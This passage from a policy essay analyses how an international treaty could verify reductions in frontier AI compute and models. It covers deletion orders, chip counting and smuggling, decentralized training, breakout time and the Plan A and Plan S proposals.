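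The government relied mainly on the threat of punishment. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report, describes a warning of civil and criminal penalties. Millions of customers could also see that the models were no longer available. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised businesses to record when their access ended and check whether any supplier was still sending requests to the suspended models. Neither of Anthropic's statements mentions an inspection of its servers. Customers could not see whether anyone at Anthropic was still using the models, and the order did not forbid American staff from doing so.

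Researchers from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation checked the models' safeguards by testing Anthropic's old and new filters. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* lists the conditions for the models' return, which included looking for security flaws, coordinating future launches with the government and reporting malicious use. These conditions governed how Anthropic would run the models but did not reduce what the models could do.

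Compulsory deletion has a longer history, but it has involved much smaller models. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, has ordered several companies to destroy models trained on improperly obtained data. In 2021 it gave Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, 90 days to delete face recognition models developed with users' photos. A 2022 settlement required WW, formerly Weight Watchers, to delete models built with data collected from children without their parents' permission. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had to delete models derived from its face recognition system and tell outside companies to delete theirs.

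In these cases, the main evidence of deletion was the company's own written confirmation. The agency could ask for further reports and records, and a company that lied risked penalties. This may be enough for a firm that answers to a court, employs potential whistleblowers and has little use for an old face recognition model. A government hiding a strategically important model from a rival would have none of those reasons to be honest.

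The orders also left the companies with their know-how. Everalbum could have trained a new face recognition model on photos it had permission to use. A frontier developer that deleted its weights but kept its code, data and chips could repeat the training run, which for the example model took 90 days on 10,000 chips. With newer algorithms, it might take less time. Verified deletion would therefore add a few months to breakout time. It would add much more only if the developer also lost the ability to train a replacement.

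### The case for uninventing the bomb

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues, against a common view, that nuclear weapons could be uninvented. It distinguishes explicit knowledge, which people can write down and copy, from tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and from one another. Riding a bicycle takes tacit knowledge, and most people who can do it could not explain how. If designing a bomb also depends on tacit knowledge, and nobody practises for long enough, perhaps two generations, the skill will be lost when the people who have it die. Their successors would have the documents but would partly have to invent the bomb again.

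The article, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), uses three kinds of evidence. The first is the original American project. By early 1943, physicists understood the basic idea so well that Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller, a fellow physicist, not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because its task would be too easy. The laboratory grew to several thousand staff, many of them solving engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

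MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly 50 current and retired members of American nuclear weapons laboratories. By then, computer programs of up to a million lines simulated the explosions. The designers insisted that the programs were approximations and that knowing when to trust them took years of work alongside experienced colleagues. Many of them opposed a ban on nuclear tests and so had a reason to stress the value of practice, but the minority who favoured a ban did not deny that judgement mattered.

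The third kind of evidence comes from other countries' attempts to copy the bomb. The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American design in June 1945. Soviet scientists still needed four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken. Britain had more than 20 people who had worked at Los Alamos, and they wrote a manual from memory. The British project took five years and changed the design twice. By 1952 it employed over 5,000 non-industrial staff, compared with fewer than 400 in the first plans. Iraq later bought much of the equipment it needed, but by 1991 it had not finished a practical design, partly because it lacked skilled people.

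MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that after Hiroshima every later programme knew a bomb was possible, as would anyone starting again. They also accept that civilian nuclear power and conventional explosives keep some of the relevant skills alive. The copying countries had to produce plutonium or enriched uranium as well as design a bomb, so the record does not show how long design alone took. For this reason, they decline to say how many months or years the missing skill would add, and a treaty would need such a figure to count lost knowledge as a reduction.

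The most serious objection is that a crude weapon may not need much of this skill. Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, argued in the 1970s that someone who obtained the nuclear material could build a workable bomb with readily available equipment. Teller dismissed this, and Taylor later signed a more cautious analysis, which held that building a bomb would require experienced people from several fields. MacKenzie and Spinardi could not rule out a simple route. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in a CIA journal, lists requirements besides skilled people, including nuclear material, processing plants, money and institutions that can manage a large construction project. A country may fail because it lacks any one of these, so the effect of tacit knowledge is hard to isolate.

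Later events in the United States only partly support the argument. The country stopped nuclear testing in 1992, and in 2005 the official in charge of the arsenal said the working designers who had taken a weapon from concept to service "could all be carried in one bus", according to Slate's *When Knowledge Is an Endangered Thing*. But the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works* reports that the laboratories then trained successors with supercomputers and experiments that stopped short of a nuclear explosion. Senior managers at the laboratories still say the arsenal's reliability ultimately depends on expert judgement. Skills may fade without full practice, but a government that wants to preserve them can slow the loss considerably.

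### How much of AI is tacit?

More of the method is explicit in AI than in bomb design. A bomb design specifies what to make, but a technician may still fail to cast the metal properly. A training program carries out most of the steps automatically, and an exact copy works as well as the original on suitable chips.

Training a frontier model still involves skills that are hard to write down. Teams have to keep thousands of chips working together, find out why a run is going wrong and judge which small experiments will succeed at a larger scale. METR found that AI could not yet contribute very significantly on its own to the most important parts of training, which suggests that human judgement still matters there. But some of a company's advantage is knowledge that can be written down and is merely kept secret. Anthropic removed evidence from METR's assessment because it might help competitors,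 which implies that they could learn something useful from a written account. Secrets of this kind last as long as the documents that contain them.

Countries that copied the atomic bomb usually took longer than the original project, but Chinese AI companies have stayed within months of American ones while using far fewer chips. This suggests that the necessary skill is already too widespread for one company or country to eliminate by disbanding its teams. It does not prove that skill is unimportant, because the Chinese companies have skilled teams of their own.

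A treaty might not stop people from practising the relevant skills either. Scher and colleagues' draft would still let developers train models below the limit and run large data centres for customers. The skills specific to very large training runs would probably fade first, but civilian work would preserve many of the others, much as nuclear power preserves skills needed to make bombs.

AI models also store knowledge in a way that has no close nuclear equivalent. MacKenzie and Spinardi observed that the boundary between tacit and explicit knowledge shifts as people build skills into machines. Current models already write training code and help with research, so a country that kept them would keep some of its researchers' know-how even if the researchers retired. This would matter more the longer a pause lasted, because the saved models would still contain skills that people had forgotten.

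### What South Africa gave up

South Africa built six nuclear bombs and abandoned the programme in 1989. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 and revealed the bombs in 1993, after dismantling them. The government destroyed the design documents, but the engineers still knew what they had learned. The bombs also used a comparatively simple design. In a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, Mackenzie and Spinardi cite the programme as one that had to some extent taken short cuts.

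South Africa could disarm without anyone forgetting how to build the bombs. The bombs needed highly enriched uranium, and international inspectors could compare what the country declared with the enrichment plant's operating records. The uranium stayed in the country under inspection. MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves considered control over such material the key part of any effort to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. They thought lost skill could somewhat slow a country that started again, giving intelligence agencies more time to notice.

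By the same reasoning, an AI treaty could leave researchers' knowledge alone and control the chips they need to use it. South Africa was an unusually favourable case, because its government had already decided it was better off without the bombs and wanted to be believed. It opened its records to the inspectors, whereas a government that secretly wanted to keep a model would have strong reason to obstruct inspectors.

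The comparison also fails because weights can be copied, which is their biggest difference from warheads. Once South Africa had melted down the metal from its bombs, its engineers would have had to build new ones to rearm, whereas an AI developer that had kept a secret copy of its weights would only have to load the file onto 13 chips.

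## How exact the count would have to be

Running a hidden model may take only 13 chips, far too few for any count to rule out. Training a new one takes many more, and the number needed for training sets how accurate a count must be. A run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy about 7,900 H100s for a year at 40% of their maximum speed. The world had about 20.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If a treaty banned runs of 10^26 FLOP, and one cheat held all the uncounted chips, inspectors would have to miss fewer than about one chip in 2,600, or 0.04% of the total. For New START's 1,550 warheads, 0.04% would be less than one warhead.

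This margin would shrink quickly. If algorithms became six times as efficient, about 1,300 H100s could train an equally capable model in a year, or one in 15,000 of the 2025 stock. If the stock also grew for another year at the 2.6-fold annual rate that Epoch AI reports, 1,300 H100s would be about one in 40,000. A cheat could also halve the number of chips needed by training for two years.

Some agreements could tolerate much larger errors. A ban at 10^27 FLOP would allow inspectors to miss about one chip in 250. A treaty meant only to keep two countries' total compute roughly equal could tolerate an error of several per cent, since a few thousand hidden chips would hardly affect the balance. The tolerable error also depends on what a hidden run would achieve. At first, a secret run of 10^26 FLOP would roughly match models that companies already sell, so the cheater would gain little. Better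 algorithms would make the same run more valuable each year.

Published estimates are far less accurate than this. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates Google's own TPU chips alone at 3.1 million to 4.5 million H100-equivalents. The gap between those figures is about 180 times the hidden stock in the example. An official register should be much more accurate. Its main error would be unregistered chips, so inspectors would need ways to find them.

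### What inspectors can see

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: tracking new chips, preventing violations at monitored sites, and finding hidden chips. They think governments could manage the first two even as the compute limit fell. In the worst case, governments could halt production at the few factories that matter or cut the power to a monitored data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first. Two of the eight proposals they reviewed, by Aguirre and by Al Ramiah and colleagues, include no measures for finding them.

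If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, they would have to search only for chips sold before the treaty began. Much of that stock would be easy to register, because five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The rest would be harder to register. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that, after further tracing, around a million chips would still have no known owner. Knowing who owns a chip also does not reveal where it is. Epoch AI has identified the sites of only 15% of the world's chips, although it looked only for large sites, using satellite images, building permits and company documents.

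A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and usually needs cooling towers or large chillers, although the building may cover only 2,000 square metres. Few ordinary buildings of that size have such equipment, so the site stands out in satellite images. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which a computer program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones in the sample. Electricity records also become less useful below about 10 megawatts. One estimate puts the number of data centres worldwide at 335 to 1,325 above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

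The 7,900 H100s in the example would draw about 8 megawatts, just below the level at which satellites are reliable. The 1,300 needed a year later would be well below it. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that the 10,000-chip figure rests on a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But the figure assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

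Inspectors can learn much more about training runs at declared sites. Ansari rates 20 ways of monitoring or controlling hardware by how close they are to practical use. Cloud companies' billing records and rough power readings are usable now. Software has distinguished AI training from other work with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator trying to fool it. Meters built into chips still need research. One design would add less than 1% to an H100's transistor count, so the main obstacle is the lack of a working prototype.

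*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring a data centre as a whole, at its link to the outside world. This would give inspectors raw evidence of how the operator used the chips. The paper explicitly leaves the problem of undeclared chips to other work.

Some computation could go uncounted even at declared sites. The forum post *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* considers how to check that chips supposedly serving customers are not secretly training a model. One standard it suggests is accounting for more than 95% of the computation, though its author knows of no prototype that achieves this. That standard is meant to slow secret training substantially, but it would be too loose for a ban at 10^26 FLOP. Five per cent of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 was about 85,000 H100-equivalents, almost 11 times the hidden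 stock in the example. The 6% error that Dean and Larsen hope for in their audits would leave slightly more uncounted.

| What inspectors count | Main evidence | State of the method in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New chips | Production and sales records from a few factories | Feasible now |
| Chips already sold | Sales records, owners' declarations, informants | Feasible for most chips, but perhaps a million would remain untraced |
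| Sites with 10,000 or more H100s | Satellite images, electricity use | Mostly works if nobody hides the site |
| Sites with 1,000 H100s or fewer | Satellite images, electricity use, informants | Unreliable |
| Training runs at declared sites | Billing records, power readings, meters on chips | Records and rough power readings usable now; meters only proposed |
| Weights | Almost none | No way to rule out hidden copies |

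### Smuggled and rented chips

Smuggling gives some idea of how many chips official records can miss. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about 3% of the world's stock, a third of China's, and 84 times the hidden stock in the example.

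Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. It first added up the diversions alleged in indictments and press reports, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases, which gave about 530,000. It then estimated how much the dealers in China's grey market were selling, which gave about 700,000. That agreement is mildly reassuring, but both methods involve a lot of guesswork. For example, Epoch AI put the share of diverted chips that had come to light at anywhere from 10% to 80%.

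Other evidence suggests that smuggling is substantial. *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National Security Interests* (2025), from the American think tank CNAS, gives a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips smuggled in 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The American non-profit C4ADS (2026) used trade and government records to identify three likely routes for restricted chips, including direct purchases by Chinese universities.

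Even China's total compute is uncertain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates it from demand at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. This nearly matches a colleague's estimate from supply, though the author warns that both could contain errors that happen to cancel out. Epoch AI's smuggling figures imply a total closer to 2 million. Differences in dates and definitions may explain part of the gap.

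A treaty would probably miss fewer chips than export controls that China never accepted. If the treaty let countries keep their chips, China could declare the smuggled ones. The 660,000 is an estimate of how many chips American controls failed to stop, and China might hide far fewer from inspectors. But a government that wanted a secret stock could start with chips that already had no reliable paper trail.

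Rented chips raise a different problem, because the country that hosts them may not be the one that uses them. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes a Shanghai start-up that used about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips in Indonesia, and a $1.2 billion deal that gave the Chinese company Tencent access to 15,000 B200s through a Japanese provider. Such rentals were legal under American law when Tan wrote in May 2026, but a rule that took effect in November now requires licences for some of them.

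Tan considers 2,300 chips enough to adapt a frontier model but far too few to train one. That looks too reassuring after Kaplan's disclosure about Anthropic's training runs. By Epoch AI's figures, a B200 is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s. If the start-up's 2,300 chips were as fast as B200s, they could perform 10^26 operations in about 17 months, and Tencent's 15,000 could do it in less than three months.

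Nobody knows how much compute China rents in total. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure is roughly all the compute available to rent commercially. A treaty would have to count chips by user as well as by location, or a country could stay under its limit by renting abroad.

### Training across many small sites

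A developer can also spread a training run across many sites. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a while, and then the sites combine their changes over the internet. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), the largest such runs used about a thousandth as much compute as the largest ordinary runs. Their compute had been growing 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier training. Epoch AI thinks the method could work at frontier scale but doubts that the small companies and volunteers behind it will gather enough chips this decade.

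A government with a hidden stock of chips would not need volunteers. Its main disadvantage would be lower efficiency. Spreading training from one site to eight has the same effect as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5, and Epoch AI roughly extrapolates a factor of six for 10,000 sites. One year of algorithmic progress at the sixfold rate would offset the loss at 10,000 sites.

The model in *Covenant-72B* (2026) shows what was already possible by March 2026. Its developers trained 72 billion weights on about 1.1 trillion tokens over ordinary internet connections, with participants free to join and leave. By the usual rule of thumb, that took

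6 × (7.2 × 10^10) × (1.1 × 10^12) ≈ 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP.

This is about a two-hundredth of 10^26 FLOP, so the method is still far from the scale in the example. But it is almost half the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft and 48 times the level at which the draft requires approval. The draft would count the sites as one cluster, but inspectors would first have to discover that the sites were being used together.

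### Do weak checks add up?

Optimists reply that a cheat would have to get past every check at once. Scher and colleagues would combine chip tracking, compulsory reporting, intelligence, electricity records, short-notice inspections and whistleblowers. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists four kinds of check: audits, software records, hardware and whistleblower protection. If five independent checks each had a 25% chance of exposing a secret project within a year, the chance of at least one exposing it would be 1 − 0.75^5, or 76%. If each had a 10% chance, it would be 41%.

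The staff of a secret project would also have to keep quiet. If each of 200 people had a 1% chance of revealing it in a given year, the chance that at least one did would be 87%. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, proposes relying heavily on human sources. American and Chinese inspectors would be placed inside each other's AI companies, where they could see messages, code and records of chip use, and question employees. To find projects outside those companies, governments would compare chipmakers' sales records with the chips each country had declared.

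Epoch AI describes a case in which the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The comparison revealed a gap of about 50,000 chips but not where they had gone.

Pessimists can answer that the checks are not independent, because most of them weaken as the project shrinks. A smaller site uses less power, looks more ordinary and employs fewer people. Reducing the staff from 200 to 20 lowers the chance of a leak in the example from 87% to 18%, and AI that does more of the research could reduce the staff further. A government could also choose loyal people and threaten them with prison if they leak. Inspectors inside known companies would be unlikely to notice a project that never used those companies' staff or chips.

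The detection rates in these examples are invented, and there is little evidence for better ones. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible mechanisms, some for finding covert projects, but ranks them by an informal judgement of costs and benefits. A 76% chance of exposure might deter a government with much to lose, but it would be less likely to deter one that expected a single successful run to give it a lasting lead.

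Inspectors would also have to discover hidden chips before a training run finished. A hidden stock of 7,900 H100s would need a year to reach 10^26 FLOP, but 32,000 would need only three months. Epoch AI notes that catching one smuggler can reveal many earlier shipments. This helps researchers estimate how many chips have gone missing, but it would not help inspectors stop a run that had already finished.

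## What a step-by-step reduction would remove

Even if inspectors could count chips accurately enough, two governments would still have to agree on how many to give up and how fast. START I lowered its ceilings in stages, and each stage removed similar weapons. With AI, equal cuts in chips can reduce capability by very different amounts from one stage to the next.

### A schedule for a million chips

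Suppose a country has one million H100-equivalents, each capable of 10^15 FLOP/s, and runs them at 40% of their maximum speed. If it has N chips left, a training run of 10^26 FLOP takes

10^26 / (N × 10^15 × 0.4 × 86,400) ≈ 2.9 million / N days,

where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. The last column of the table gives the number of copies of the earlier example model that the same chips could run, at 13 chips a copy.

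| Chips left | Time for a run of 10^26 FLOP | Running copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 2.9 days | 76,900 |
| 900,000 | 3.2 days | 69,200 |
| 500,000 | 5.8 days | 38,500 |
| 200,000 | 14 days | 15,400 |
| 100,000 (a 90% cut) | 29 days | 7,700 |
| 10,000 (a 99% cut) | 290 days | 770 |

If the country gives up 100,000 chips at a time, each step removes about 7,700 running copies. The first step lengthens the training run by only eight hours, the ninth lengthens it by two weeks, and the tenth ends training. Early steps therefore greatly reduce the country's everyday AI work but barely restrict its training.

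The early steps look even weaker if the country was not using all its chips for training. If it used a tenth of its million chips, the run would have taken 29 days. After a 90% cut, it could still finish in 29 days by using all its remaining chips for the run.

START I lowered its limit on attributed warheads in stages, by 34% in total. Cutting the number of chips by the same percentage would lengthen the run from 2.9 days to 4.4.

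Cutting by a fixed percentage each time would make the steps more even, since each halving of the stock doubles the training time. After seven halvings, the run would take just over a year. But if the country halved its stock once a year while algorithms became six times as efficient each year, training would get faster despite the cuts. After the first year, it could train an equally capable model in about one day instead of three. To keep the training time at three days, it would have to give up 83% of its remaining chips every year.

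### What one step means for each unit

A treaty that counted something other than chips would remove something else with each step.

| Unit | What one step removes | How a country could show it | How soon it could undo the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Running copies at first, training only after deep cuts | Serial numbers and wreckage | Months if chip factories still operate, perhaps a decade if not |
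| Training compute | The largest future models, but no existing ones | Code and records at inspected sites | As long as the next run takes |
| Share of compute for research | Experiments and new training | Audited accounts | Almost at once |
| Weights | One model, if no copy survives | Mostly its own word | Minutes with a hidden copy, months by retraining |
| Running copies | Work by existing models | Audited usage records | Almost at once, if it keeps the chips |
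| Measured capability | Use of models above the ceiling | Test scores | Almost at once, if it keeps the withdrawn models |

Only chips leave wreckage when destroyed, but a treaty could also take chips out of use without destroying them, by having the owner switch them off and let inspectors seal them. The owner would lose the chips' computing power, but could break the seals and restart them, perhaps within days. In the accounts that Dean and Larsen propose, a switched-off chip would count as idle, so a treaty would need a separate entry for chips that a country had promised to keep off.

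A country that moves chips to a monitored site loses no computing power. Its rival gains a warning of misuse, because the owner would first have to expel or deceive the inspectors. Giving chips other work, such as serving customers, constrains the owner even less, since it can return them to research by changing the schedule.

Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, the treaty's technical body could also restrict the bandwidth of the links between chips, according to a short version from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *Summary* (2026). This would hurt training more than ordinary use, because chips answering separate requests exchange far less data. A reduction could therefore start with these links and spare most of the everyday work that the schedule above removes first. But an owner could reconnect the machines fairly quickly, and developers can already train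 models over slow links, though less efficiently.

### Breakout time

A country's breakout time, which is how soon it could regain what it gave up, depends on whether it wants to recover all its chips or only to build one forbidden model.

The country that destroyed 900,000 of its million chips would replace them in about eight months if its stock had been growing 2.6-fold a year, like the world's, and factories kept supplying it at that pace. If it had destroyed only half, replacing them would take about five months. But even with the 100,000 chips it kept, the country could break a ban on training runs of 10^26 FLOP by finishing one in 29 days. Its rival would therefore have less than a month's warning of a new model, compared with about eight months' warning of a restored stock.

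Storing chips gives even less protection. A country that had sealed the 900,000 chips in a warehouse could use them again as soon as it had power and cooling for them. Storing warheads had the same weakness under START I.

The factories matter more than the existing chips. If a treaty closed the factories too, Scher and colleagues think a country might need a decade or more to rebuild the necessary infrastructure. Larger projects also take longer to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* guesses that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the lead time. A country that kept its buildings and power lines would probably avoid some of that delay.

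Scher and colleagues still let chips and factories remain, because they think strong verification and a willingness to enforce the rules would be enough. Their draft requires 12 months' notice of withdrawal. During that year the coalition could act to ensure that the departing country did not keep the means to build superintelligence, and the country would have to cooperate. A government that followed the rules would therefore have to give up more by leaving than by staying, but one that ignored them could use a million chips to pass the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in 42 minutes.

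### What builds up under a limit

Breakout is faster if a country leaves an agreement with more than it had when it joined. Overhang is the unused compute, algorithms or models that build up under a limit and allow a fast jump in capability if the limit ends.

Larsen and colleagues point out that almost every proposal for slowing AI creates some overhang, and that the kind depends on the rule. Under a cap on loss, researchers keep finding better algorithms that nobody is allowed to use in a large training run. If the cap ended after a year at the sixfold rate, a developer could get six times as much from the same chips. A cap on research compute leaves chips doing other work that a company could move back to research. Under the 15% cap described earlier, it could increase its research compute 4.4-fold as soon as the cap ended, or more if it had bought chips in the meantime. Under a deployment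 lag, companies accumulate capable models that their researchers could start using the day the rule lapsed.

Larsen and colleagues modelled how capability would develop under each of these rules. For the cap on loss, they plot a simplified case in which the cap holds down all general capability. Once a company breaks the cap or the cap is relaxed, they expect very quick catch-up growth, possibly back to near the original trend. Pachocki's actual proposal would leave slightly less room for catch-up growth, because developers could keep improving their models after pretraining.

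They still think a delay can be worthwhile. In their view, an overhang does net harm only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the time gained beforehand. The overhang may also never cause a jump, because the limit might stay in place or governments might lift it gradually.

Suppose AI would reach some dangerous level in nine months, but a limit stops all progress for a year and then collapses, after which progress is three times as fast as before. AI then reaches the dangerous level after 15 months, six months later than it would have without the limit. However, the last stretch takes three months instead of nine, which leaves less time to study increasingly dangerous models. If the level had been 18 months away, the same limit would not have delayed it at all, and progress after the collapse would still have been three times as fast. A short limit therefore makes most sense if danger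 is close or if governments use the time to prepare a longer one. Dean and Larsen would use the year that their 15% cap might gain to set up either Plan A or Plan S.

### Plan A

Plan A is the policy in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) present it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

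Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a blogger who wrote some of the scenario, says that under the deal the two governments would take joint control of new chips, find an estimated 98.5% of existing ones and move them to data centres that each side can audit. Companies could then train models up to a capability ceiling, which both countries would raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they would pause at about the level of the most brilliant humans and use those models to work on AI safety.

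Both the ceiling and the amount of hardware rise under this plan. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* calculates that the world's compute would grow about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033, and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the deal broke down in 2033, an explosion that would have taken a year with 2030's compute could be over in about two weeks. In 2040 it could take less than a day. Companies would also have to publish their algorithms, including those the governments had judged too dangerous to use, so a country that broke the deal could start using those immediately.

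Plan A proposes what it calls mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, and its chips would stop working without regular encrypted messages from China. China would put its data centres in Canada, and its chips would depend on messages from the United States. If either side cheated, the other could destroy the cheater's data centres. Plan A therefore removes nothing unless it fails, in which case nearly every working chip could be lost.

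Forethought doubts that governments would carry out the threat. They would have to notice the cheating and act within days. They would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. Fear of retaliation, which deters nuclear attacks, would in this case deter enforcement, because a country that destroyed its rival's data centres would expect to lose its own.

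These doubts matter because the deal would have to last a decade. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that the plan's own analysis gives a roughly 48% chance that the agreement collapses or is seriously impaired within ten years.

Supporters of Plan A have reasons for not going slower. Astral Codex Ten argues that a deal that achieves nothing for 50 years will probably fall apart, that a secret project could use the missing 1.5% of chips to catch up, and that better technology will eventually let small groups train dangerous models. The AI Futures Project thinks such a project would need more than a decade to catch up.

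Forethought would prefer a halt to building chips and factories, with capability rising slowly through better software, though it is unsure which approach is safer. Larger models that reason in readable text are probably easier to supervise than smaller ones that do not, and software leaks more easily than hardware. But governments could add chips later if they needed to, whereas getting rid of existing, valuable data centres would be very hard. Even this version would only slow growth, because the permitted models would keep improving.

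To turn Plan A into a reduction, the two governments would have to lower the capability ceiling, withdraw models above it and shrink the stock of chips, including those the plan lets countries keep in "cold storage", out of their rivals' reach. The United States would own 80% of the stored chips and China 8%, so if a treaty cut only working chips, the balance between the two countries would depend on the stored ones.

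A deep cut would also make the missing 1.5% more important. In the example of a million chips, 15,000 are missing. They hardly matter alongside the other 985,000, but a 99% cut in the declared stock would leave only 9,850 declared chips. The country could then use both stocks to finish the 10^26 FLOP run in 116 days, while its rival would expect the run to take 294 days on the declared chips alone.

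### Plan S

Dean and Larsen call MIRI's proposal, the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, Plan S. Plan S is much stricter than Plan A because it would stop the growth of frontier AI for as long as necessary, possibly decades, instead of letting capability rise under supervision. It would also ban research into methods that greatly increase capability or reduce the compute needed, which should limit the algorithmic overhang. But people could keep using today's models, and countries could keep their chips.

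The draft does contain ways to take chips out of use. MIRI explains that a data centre would have to close if inspectors could not verify what its chips were doing, and that a country that broke the rules might have to give up hardware. But the draft has no timetable for reducing the number of chips a compliant country holds each year.

MIRI also describes a gradual path to the agreement, but its stages add promises instead of removing units. The United States and China would begin by promising not to use AI for things like cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and by tracking the chips in their own countries. Later they would tell each other about major training runs in advance, and then test ways of verifying limits on training. These steps could help governments learn a lot about each other's compliance, which would make a later cut easier to negotiate.

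Scher and colleagues cite START I as a precedent for their limit on training, noting that it required each side to phase out more than 4,000 warheads. Those warheads already existed, whereas the limit would shrink only future training runs.

A true reduction would require a timetable for destroying chips and closing factories, with cuts that outpace any remaining algorithmic progress. It would also have to restrict the use of existing models. Scher and colleagues want to stop before anyone trains a model that is dangerous merely to run, because controlling inference would need more invasive measures than controlling training. A government that agreed to such a timetable would give up the medical, scientific and commercial uses of those chips. Published weights would still be available to anyone with enough hardware to run them.
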